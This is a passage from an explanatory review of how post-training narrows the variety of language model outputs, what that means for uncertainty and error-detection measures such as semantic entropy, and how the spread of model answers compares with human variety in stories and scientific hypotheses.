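On tasks with right answers, researchers can check for shared habits by seeing whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture also agreed on errors more often. Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' answers and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared confident errors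 on hard science questions, though with only 12 such questions the overlap could be due to chance.

A request for a metaphor has no wrong answers to reveal the correlation in this way. A user who sees ten models give the river metaphor cannot tell from the answers alone how many independent choices they represent.

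## How preference training lowers dispersion

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Its developer then trains it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and usually also trains it on preferences. In preference training, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and the chatbot learns to give the preferred kind more often. Its answers to the same prompt then usually vary less than the base model's, which may explain some of the repeated metaphors and poems in the previous section.

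*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) attributes part of this loss to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like and trust text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters with this tendency, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, and the model learns the same preference.

### From a rater's taste to an exponent

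Zhang and colleagues write the reward that an answer y earns in training as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training looks for the distribution π with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β KL(π ∥ π_ref) for moving away from the base model. The solution multiplies each starting probability by e raised to r/β and rescales. With the biased reward, this becomes

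π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal merit, so it cancels out. Among these answers, training raises each probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the raters have no bias, γ is 1 and the probabilities don't change. Any positive bias shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose a base model proposes the four mechanisms of antibiotic resistance from the first section with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and γ is 3. The cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1.

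| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Efflux pump | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Enzyme | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Altered target | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Biofilm | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Chance that ten samples include the biofilm | 65% | 10% |

The model has learned nothing about bacteria, yet an error detector would rate it as more certain than before.

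The example treats each mechanism as a single answer, but the formula applies to exact wordings. If the pump's 0.4 came from four wordings at 0.1 each, and the other mechanisms had one wording each, the pump would fall to 0.10 and the enzyme would rise to 0.68. An idea with many possible wordings may therefore end up less probable than an idea that started out less common but has one stock phrasing.

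### How strong is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and found that raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. Their estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

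Some of this preference may be justified, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer is probably also easier for a base model to predict. The size of γ also remains uncertain, so the power of 3 above is only an illustration. The fit used the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, a common setting, inserting 0.57 directly gives a γ of 6.7. For an answer of 100 tokens, the equivalent weight on the whole answer is 0.0057, which gives a γ of only 1.06. Even a γ of 1.06 could matter for long answers, whose log-probabilities can differ by tens of nats.

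Preference training can also narrow the range of answers without any typicality bias. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by e², or about 7.4. Slight preferences among good answers can thus become large differences in how often the model gives them.

### Narrowing before any preferences

Supervised fine-tuning uses no ratings, yet it often removes more variety than preference training does. Zhang and colleagues tested this on poem continuations from Tulu-3 70B, whose developers published a version from each training stage. They measured variety as 100% minus the average cosine similarity between answers. It fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

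The balance depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used 15 tasks to compare three ways of training the same base model, Olmo 3 7B. The Think version learned from the written reasoning of two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's fine-tuned model and then learned from a wider mix of sources. A third group of models used only reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards that a program can check. The table shows the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's variety.

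| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93 |

Preference training reduced Think's dispersion only slightly because it was already low. Typicality bias might still have contributed indirectly, since Think's two teachers were finished chatbots and Think could have learned their narrow range of responses.

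Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. They found that 83% remained for instructions with strict format rules, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and under 10% for one set of programming problems. For stories, which can't be checked for correctness, the effective number in 16 samples, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

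Semantic entropy might not detect this narrowing of stories at all. An entailment model still rated the trained models' stories as contradicting one another more than they agreed, so strict two-way entailment would put most of them in separate clusters, and the entropy would be near its maximum.

Models now supply many of the preference judgements used in training, which could create a loop where narrowed models reward narrow writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) looked for this loop in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Training made the models' stories 7% to 25% more predictable per token to a model from the other family, and nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. When judging which story was better, the trained models favoured predictable stories only slightly more than their base models did. The estimated shift was under one percentage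 point, although the data do not rule out a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most. This is some evidence against a loop, but it does not test Zhang and colleagues' theory, which concerns human raters.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

If training has made the most typical answer dominate, a user can ask for a set of answers instead, because a typical set is varied. Verbalized Sampling, the method the paper is named after, might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities rather than one joke. On poems, stories and jokes, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. With Tulu-3 70B after preference training, it kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, while ordinary requests kept 23.8%.

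The model could therefore still produce much of that variety. The probabilities are not always the reason it appears. In a separate test, people rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
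| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, while adding probabilities produced nearly all the gain for stories. For short factual answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from Verbalized Sampling over a plain list. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid answers, a plain request for a list covered 92.8% of the valid answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A version of the original prompt without probabilities covered only 76.3% with GPT-4o, so most of that model's gap came from where and how the prompt asked for the list.

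Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and that the extra demands of the prompt could lower the quality of smaller models' answers.

Asking for five answers to the antibiotic question would probably bring back the biofilm answer, but it would not make dispersion usable as an error signal again. Even a model that would always answer "insulin" when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack must add four wrong hormones if the prompt demands five, so the spread of the list partly reflects the request. The model's stated probabilities could correct for this if it assigned nearly all the probability to insulin, but their accuracy would need a separate test.

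### Questions on which all ten samples agree

Sharpening affects error detection most when it leaves only one meaning. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a study by one independent researcher, measures how often this happens. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, whose factual questions invite common misconceptions. Liu then recorded the single-cluster rate, the share of questions whose ten answers all fell in one cluster.

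| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model | Average clusters, base to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | No public version | 28.5% | 9.26 to 3.58 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 9.28 to 8.01 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.46 to 9.31 |

Semantic entropy is zero on every question whose sampled answers all fall into one cluster, so it cannot rank these questions against one another, and its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5.

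The table shows that training can cause answers to collapse into one cluster, and that how often this happens depends on the training recipe. Liu names preference training as the main cause, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. The largest rise is in Qwen3-14B, but nobody outside the company can separate its training stages. In Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning and preference training each removed about 0.6 clusters per question. In Tulu-3, the average number of clusters rose slightly after preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed it.

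The rates also depend heavily on the clustering. Liu's main method merges two answers if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters, which measures spelling more than meaning. On the same 200 questions, two-way entailment put all ten of Qwen3-14B's answers in one cluster for only 6% to 9% of questions, depending on the entailment model. On the full set of 790 questions, the letter method gave 40% and a sentence encoder gave 79%. Liu argues that entailment separates paraphrases of the same answer, a known weakness, but the encoder may also merge answers that differ.

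The rate also depends on how long answers can be. In a test on 50 questions, it fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 8% with a limit of 200. One of Liu's robustness checks is also inconsistent with the stated clustering rule. Requiring more overlap before merging two answers can only split clusters, so the rate should not rise, but the reported rate goes from 28% to 55% as the required overlap increases from 0.3 to 0.5. The difference between base and final Qwen3-14B is more trustworthy than any single rate because both models were measured the same way on the same questions.

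These are all factual questions, and agreement on them is often desirable. When asked what happens if someone eats watermelon seeds, a model gave ten versions of the correct answer, that the seeds pass through harmlessly. Liu's results suggest that training can make semantic entropy differ greatly between two models, so a threshold tuned on one model may not suit another for open-ended tasks. The results do not show that answers to requests for hypotheses or stories would form a single cluster, and the effect of length suggests that long answers would do so less often.

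A low single-cluster rate also does not guarantee variety on creative tasks. Tulu-3 8B kept more than nine clusters per factual question, while a related 70-billion-parameter model lost over three quarters of its variety on poems. The two results differ in model size, task and measure, but a measure that counts nearly every answer as distinct can hardly detect ideas becoming more alike.

### Less randomness, but more meaning in it

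Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that training does more than shrink the range of answers. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on mathematics, programming, sentence completion and stories, with 100 prompts per task and 100 samples per prompt.

Training made the models choose among fewer words at each step. In stories, for example, the effective number of choices per token fell from 8.7 to 2.2 for Gemma 3 12B. But the trained models tended to write longer texts, so they made more choices in total. Cheng and colleagues found that the total uncertainty over a whole story, including when it would end, rose by 29% for Gemma and 2% for Qwen3 8B, but fell by 64% for Llama 3.1 8B.

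They then asked how closely the randomness of the tokens predicts differences in meaning, which they measured by the cosine distance between answers. They fitted a regression that accounts for task, length, prompt and model family. Leaving out those terms, it has the form

log-odds of diversity = constant + 0.688R for base models

log-odds of diversity = constant − 0.325 + 2.011R for trained models

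where R is the average entropy per token, in standard deviations from its mean. The slope is nearly three times as steep after training. Cheng and colleagues conclude that trained models turn randomness into differences in meaning more efficiently. This is plausible, since much of a base model's randomness goes into rambling or into continuing the prompt instead of answering it.

A steeper slope also means that variety falls more with each loss of randomness. The two lines cross where R is 0.325/1.323, or about 0.25. Below that point, a trained model has less variety of meaning than a base model with the same randomness per token. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the trained models below that point on all four tasks. Trained models can therefore use randomness more efficiently and still show the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues measured.

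For semantic entropy, the finding suggests that high dispersion in a trained model is less likely to be just noise in the wording. It does not show that the different meanings are valid, because the experiment did not measure whether answers were true or good. The comparison is also descriptive, so the change in slope could have causes other than those Cheng and colleagues propose.

### Signals from individual tokens

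A model that gives the same answer ten times may still have been uncertain about the wording. Liu measured this with token entropy, the average uncertainty over the next token while the model writes one answer. Among the questions whose samples all agreed, token entropy detected errors with a modest AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy.

Semantic Energy, from Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores. If two candidate tokens have logits of 20 and 18, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and logits of 12 and 10 give the same result. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded level reflects how much relevant training the model has had, so that the first case deserves more confidence. They score a cluster C as

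U(C) = (1/n) Σ (average of −z over the tokens of an answer)

where z is the logit of each token the model chose, the sum runs over the answers in C, and n is the total number of samples. A lower score means more confidence.

Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy with Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of factual questions. When all samples agreed, the answers were still wrong 14% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. On those questions, Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 58.9% to 66.7%. They acknowledge that the theory is weak in one respect, because training does not directly fix the level of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

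Neither study tested open-ended tasks, and the formula for Semantic Energy may work poorly on them. It sums over the answers in a cluster but divides by the total number of samples, so small clusters look uncertain even when their logits are high. Suppose every answer to the antibiotic question has an average logit of 20. The efflux pump hypothesis, which appears in four of the ten samples, scores −8, and the biofilm hypothesis, which appears in one, scores −2. A wrong answer to a trivia question that appears in all ten samples with an average logit of 12 scores −12, so it looks more reliable than either valid hypothesis.

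Dividing by cluster size would remove this penalty, but the model's choice between a pump and an enzyme would still affect the token scores. Token entropy rises at that choice whether the model has learned that both are valid or is guessing, so the proof by Tomov and colleagues also applies to token entropy. The proof does not cover logits or internal states, but the internal states that Tomov and colleagues tested did little better than semantic entropy.

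A user who wants other valid answers may learn more from the probabilities at one token than from the average entropy per token. If a model has written "Time is a" and gives "river" a probability of 0.85, the probabilities at that token show the 0.15 left for other continuations, whereas there is a one in five chance that ten samples all continue with "river". The average would hide these alternatives, because the choice between "river" and everything else adds only about 0.02 nats per token to the entropy of a 20-token answer. The right token is easy to find in a short metaphor, but a model may settle on the main idea of a paragraph-long hypothesis over many words.

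## Human stories as a standard for dispersion

A base model's answers usually vary more than a chatbot's, but their spread is not necessarily right for the task either. Researchers can instead set the standard for dispersion by giving many people the same prompt and measuring how much their answers differ. By that standard, a model is too uniform if its answers vary less than people's and too scattered if they vary more.

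In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on translation, text simplification, stories and dialogue, using prompts with at least five human answers each. They subtracted the average distance between human answers to a prompt from the average distance between a model's answers. The result was negative for translation and simplification, meaning the model's answers varied less than the human ones. For example, ten translators translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten samples from a translation model contained the same phrase.

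For stories and dialogue, the models varied somewhat more than people, and the extra variety was often a fault. When a speaker in one dialogue had to take a business call, the human replies were all brief agreements, while the model produced rambling replies, including one with an instruction to find a friend instead. The story model was a version of GPT-2 trained on stories from the same internet forum as the human stories. It had no preference training, so this result does not conflict with the narrow range of later chatbots' output.

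Giulianelli and colleagues also split the human answers into two groups and compared them. This control shows how close a score can realistically get, since even two groups of people do not match exactly.

### A hundred thousand stories

*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) compares human and model stories on a larger scale. It uses 500 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt, with ten human stories for each. Four small models each wrote ten stories per prompt under each of five decoding strategies, or rules for choosing the next token, for a total of 100,000 stories. Two of the strategies were temperatures of 0.7 and 1.2, and the other three excluded improbable or untypical tokens in different ways.

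Each set of ten stories received three scores, each averaged over the set's 45 pairs of stories. Semantic variety is one minus the cosine similarity of the two stories' vectors. Lexical variety is one minus the fraction of their combined vocabulary that the two stories share. Syntactic variety applies the same formula to pairs of adjacent parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. The human stories averaged 0.645 for semantic variety, 0.328 for lexical and 0.315 for syntactic. The lexical figure is puzzling because it means that two stories of about 300 words by different people share, on average, two thirds of their combined vocabulary.

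In statistics, a credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. Garces Arias and colleagues build theirs from the variety scores. Each prompt's three scores define a point, and the set is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all 500 points. They compare the human shape with the shape for each combination of model and strategy. The scores measure only how far apart the stories are, so a model could match the human shape exactly with completely different stories.

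The best combination, Gemma 2B at temperature 0.7, reached a calibration score of 0.434, where 1 would be a perfect match. This score is hard to interpret because the paper defines calibration as the overlap between the corners of the two shapes, but its results list overlap separately, at only 0.033 for the same combination. The score presumably also reflects the distance between the shapes' centres and the ratio of their volumes, which the results list beside it.

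Garces Arias and colleagues infer from the low overlap that people and models occupy largely separate regions. Low overlap does not establish this, because one shape can fit just inside a slightly larger one without any of their corners being close together. They also did not compare two groups of people, so nobody knows what score a perfect imitator would get. They favoured prompts whose human stories differed most in length, which may have made the human baseline unusually varied.

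The individual results contain a pattern that the averages hide.

| Model | Calibration at temperature 0.7 | Calibration at temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, base | 0.333 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 2B, base | 0.434 | 0.212 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.309 | 0.399 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.196 | 0.409 |

Both base models were closer to people at the lower temperature, and both instruction-tuned models were closer at the higher one. This would happen if the base models were too varied and training had made the instruction-tuned models too uniform. Averaged over all five strategies, the two kinds of model did not differ significantly (0.274 and 0.305).

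Garces Arias and colleagues attribute 39.4% to 72.0% of each model's "epistemic" uncertainty to the decoding strategy. They calculate this share as

variance between strategies / (variance between strategies + variance within a strategy)

The first variance measures how much a model's average variety scores change from one strategy to another, and the second measures how much they change from prompt to prompt under the same strategy. The formula does not use human stories, so its result does not show how much of the gap between models and people a better strategy could close. Adding a more extreme temperature to the test would probably raise the result. Calling the variance between strategies epistemic is also misleading, since changing the temperature does not change what a model knows.

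### Newer models and the average story

Those four models are small and old, but newer ones also write more uniform stories than people do. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 44 prompts from the same forum. They used pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers probably hadn't copied each other's ideas.

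An automatic judge read a reference story and chose which of two other stories had the more similar narrative. When only one of the two came from the same model as the reference, the judge chose that story 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When a person wrote the reference and the two candidates were by a different person and a model, the judge usually chose the model's story, and chose the human one only 30.8% of the time.

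This makes sense if models write stories close to the average human story. When points scatter around an average, the mean squared distance between two points is twice the mean squared distance from a point to the average. Each of a model's stories can then resemble human stories even though, as a collection, they vary less than human stories do.

This compares one model with many people, and a single writer who answered the same prompt ten times might also repeat ideas. But it is the right comparison for studying what happens when many writers use the same model.

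### Professional writers

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, instead measured surprisal, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in a passage. Sui gave each of 28 models published *New Yorker* stories and stories from writing workshops, up to a given sentence, then measured the model's surprisal on the writer's next sentence and on a continuation of the same length that the model wrote.

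The writers' sentences had 2.0 to 3.9 times the surprisal of the models' own continuations. The ratio was between 2.1 and 2.3 for base models, and instruction tuning usually raised it. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 2.21 to 3.90 on the *New Yorker* stories. The gap widened significantly in 18 of 22 comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B on both collections.

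Much of this gap comes from letting each model score its own text. If p is the model's distribution and h the writers', the expected surprisals are

model's own text: H(p)

human text: H(h) + KL(h ∥ p)

The second line is the cross-entropy that Tomov and colleagues used for factual questions. Even if the writers and the model were equally unpredictable (H(h) = H(p)), the human text would score higher only because it differs from what the model would write.

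Sui checked this by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score the continuations of four other instruction-tuned models. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories. Context dependence is how much the preceding story helps to predict a sentence, in nats per token. A negative gap means that the preceding story helps less with the writers' sentences than with the models'.

| Model | Surprisal ratio, scored by itself | Surprisal ratio, scored by Llama | Context gap, scored by itself | Context gap, scored by Llama |
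|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.28 | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.42 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.30 | 1.02 | −2.20 | −0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.90 | 1.14 | −1.95 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.29 | 1.14 | −1.87 | −0.62 |

The writers remained more surprising than every model, but only by 2% to 14%. Other models' prose may also be more familiar to Llama than a novelist's, so even this gap may not purely reflect unpredictability. The context gap held up better, which supports Sui's view that models' text follows more closely from what the story has already established. It still shrank by at least two thirds, so self-scoring affected it too. The check included no base models, so the finding that instruction tuning widens the gap rests on self-scoring.

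Surprisal was also only weakly related to quality. Its average rank correlation with quality scores from an automatic rater trained on experts' preferences was 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text.

### Surprise within a text and variety between texts

Sui's study has one human continuation for each passage, so it cannot show how much writers would have differed from one another. Nor can token-level uncertainty stand in for dispersion between samples. The entropy over whole texts splits into two parts:

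entropy over wordings = semantic entropy + average entropy over wordings within a cluster

In the Paris and London example from the first section, the choice of city accounted for only 0.33 of the 0.94 nats.

A model that always compares time to a river, but in different words each time, can therefore have high surprisal and a semantic entropy of zero. Conversely, if a model chooses one of ten plots with equal probability and tells each in a fixed wording of 300 tokens, its semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but the choice of plot adds less than 0.008 nats per token. The model would look almost completely predictable by surprisal, even though it can tell ten different stories.

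The size of the gap between people and models also depends on the kind of variety measured. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with model essays on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was nearly equal, at 0.825 and 0.824, but the distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Pooling essays on different topics may have hidden a narrower range of ideas in the model essays on each topic.

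### Human variety includes human error

Matching the distribution of human answers is a doubtful goal when an answer can be wrong. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers use the same distribution to represent both a model's confidence and the differences between people. An even split among three answers could therefore reflect either, as it could for the fire triangle. The human distribution is also hard to estimate, because it mixes legitimate differences with carelessness and may combine groups who answer differently.

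Few scientific questions have many independent human answers. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 researchers and doctoral students and 25 models the same questions. Each respondent predicted which features of academic papers, alone or in pairs, are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and gave a theory to explain the predictions. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 is full agreement with patterns found in the data.

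| Prediction | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

People's theories were more varied than the models', and pooling improved people's predictions more. With squared error, the error of the average prediction is exactly the average error minus the variance of the predictions. This variety helps someone who can combine the answers, but someone who takes a single answer still gets the average error. On pairs of features, a model that imitated the human answers would have been much less accurate than the models already were. Only the first of the three pooled differences is statistically significant.

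People also leave out valid hypotheses for reasons unrelated to merit. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, took research problems from recent papers and asked 26 models for hypotheses. Scientists seldom proposed that one thing has no effect on another, and every model did so even less often. Bao and colleagues link this to the habit of leaving negative results unpublished. A model that matched the scientists' published hypotheses exactly would reproduce the resulting bias against hypotheses of no effect.

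When scientists judge the hypotheses, what they already think still partly influences their ratings. In a study where 6,749 scientists rated proposals based on their own papers, they rated the proposals that resembled their own ideas as less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them.

This standard works worst for a correct hypothesis that nobody has proposed. Suppose experts explain the resistant bacteria from the first section by the four known mechanisms. A model gives the same four in the same proportions in 90% of its answers, and a fifth mechanism that no expert has suggested in the other 10%. The divergence from the human distribution is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, whether the fifth mechanism is correct or nonsense.

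The two story studies compare only the amount of variety, so they don't penalize a model for producing a new idea, but this comparison can also fail to detect nonsense. Giulianelli and colleagues found a dialogue in which a model's replies to a marriage proposal varied about as much as people's, although some of the model's were incoherent.

Collecting enough human answers is also hard. Ten people, like ten samples from a model, will miss many of the rarer ideas. The method of collection matters too, because one person asked for several answers may try to make them different, while several people asked separately may all give the first idea that comes to mind. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison with models, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

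### Tasks where the comparison is sound

Human variety is the right target when the task is to imitate a population, such as predicting how people will respond in an experiment. A narrow spread is then an error, because the people being simulated differ. On *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of such tasks, the general-purpose models examined reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human responses, while Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, reproduced 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third and fourth at predicting individuals but ninth and eleventh at matching the whole distribution.

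The comparison is also a sound way to predict what a group loses when its members rely on a model for stories or product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined five datasets and found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were significantly more alike than people's. A company that wants a wide choice of products can use this result without assuming that people produce the ideal amount of variety.

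For hypotheses, human answers are more useful as a minimum that a model should cover than as a target it should match. If three colleagues propose reasonable explanations that never appear in a model's samples, the model has missed valid answers. If the model proposes an explanation that the colleagues did not, someone has to assess it before we can tell whether it is valid.

Ilia and Aziz propose making this assessment directly, by replacing semantic entropy with the share of sampled answers that a judge finds adequate. This share predicted errors better than semantic entropy did on ambiguous questions and on guessing the next word of a passage. It requires no human distribution, but it requires a judge who can recognise a good answer that nobody has given before. It also ignores variety, so a model that proposed an efflux pump ten times would get a perfect score.
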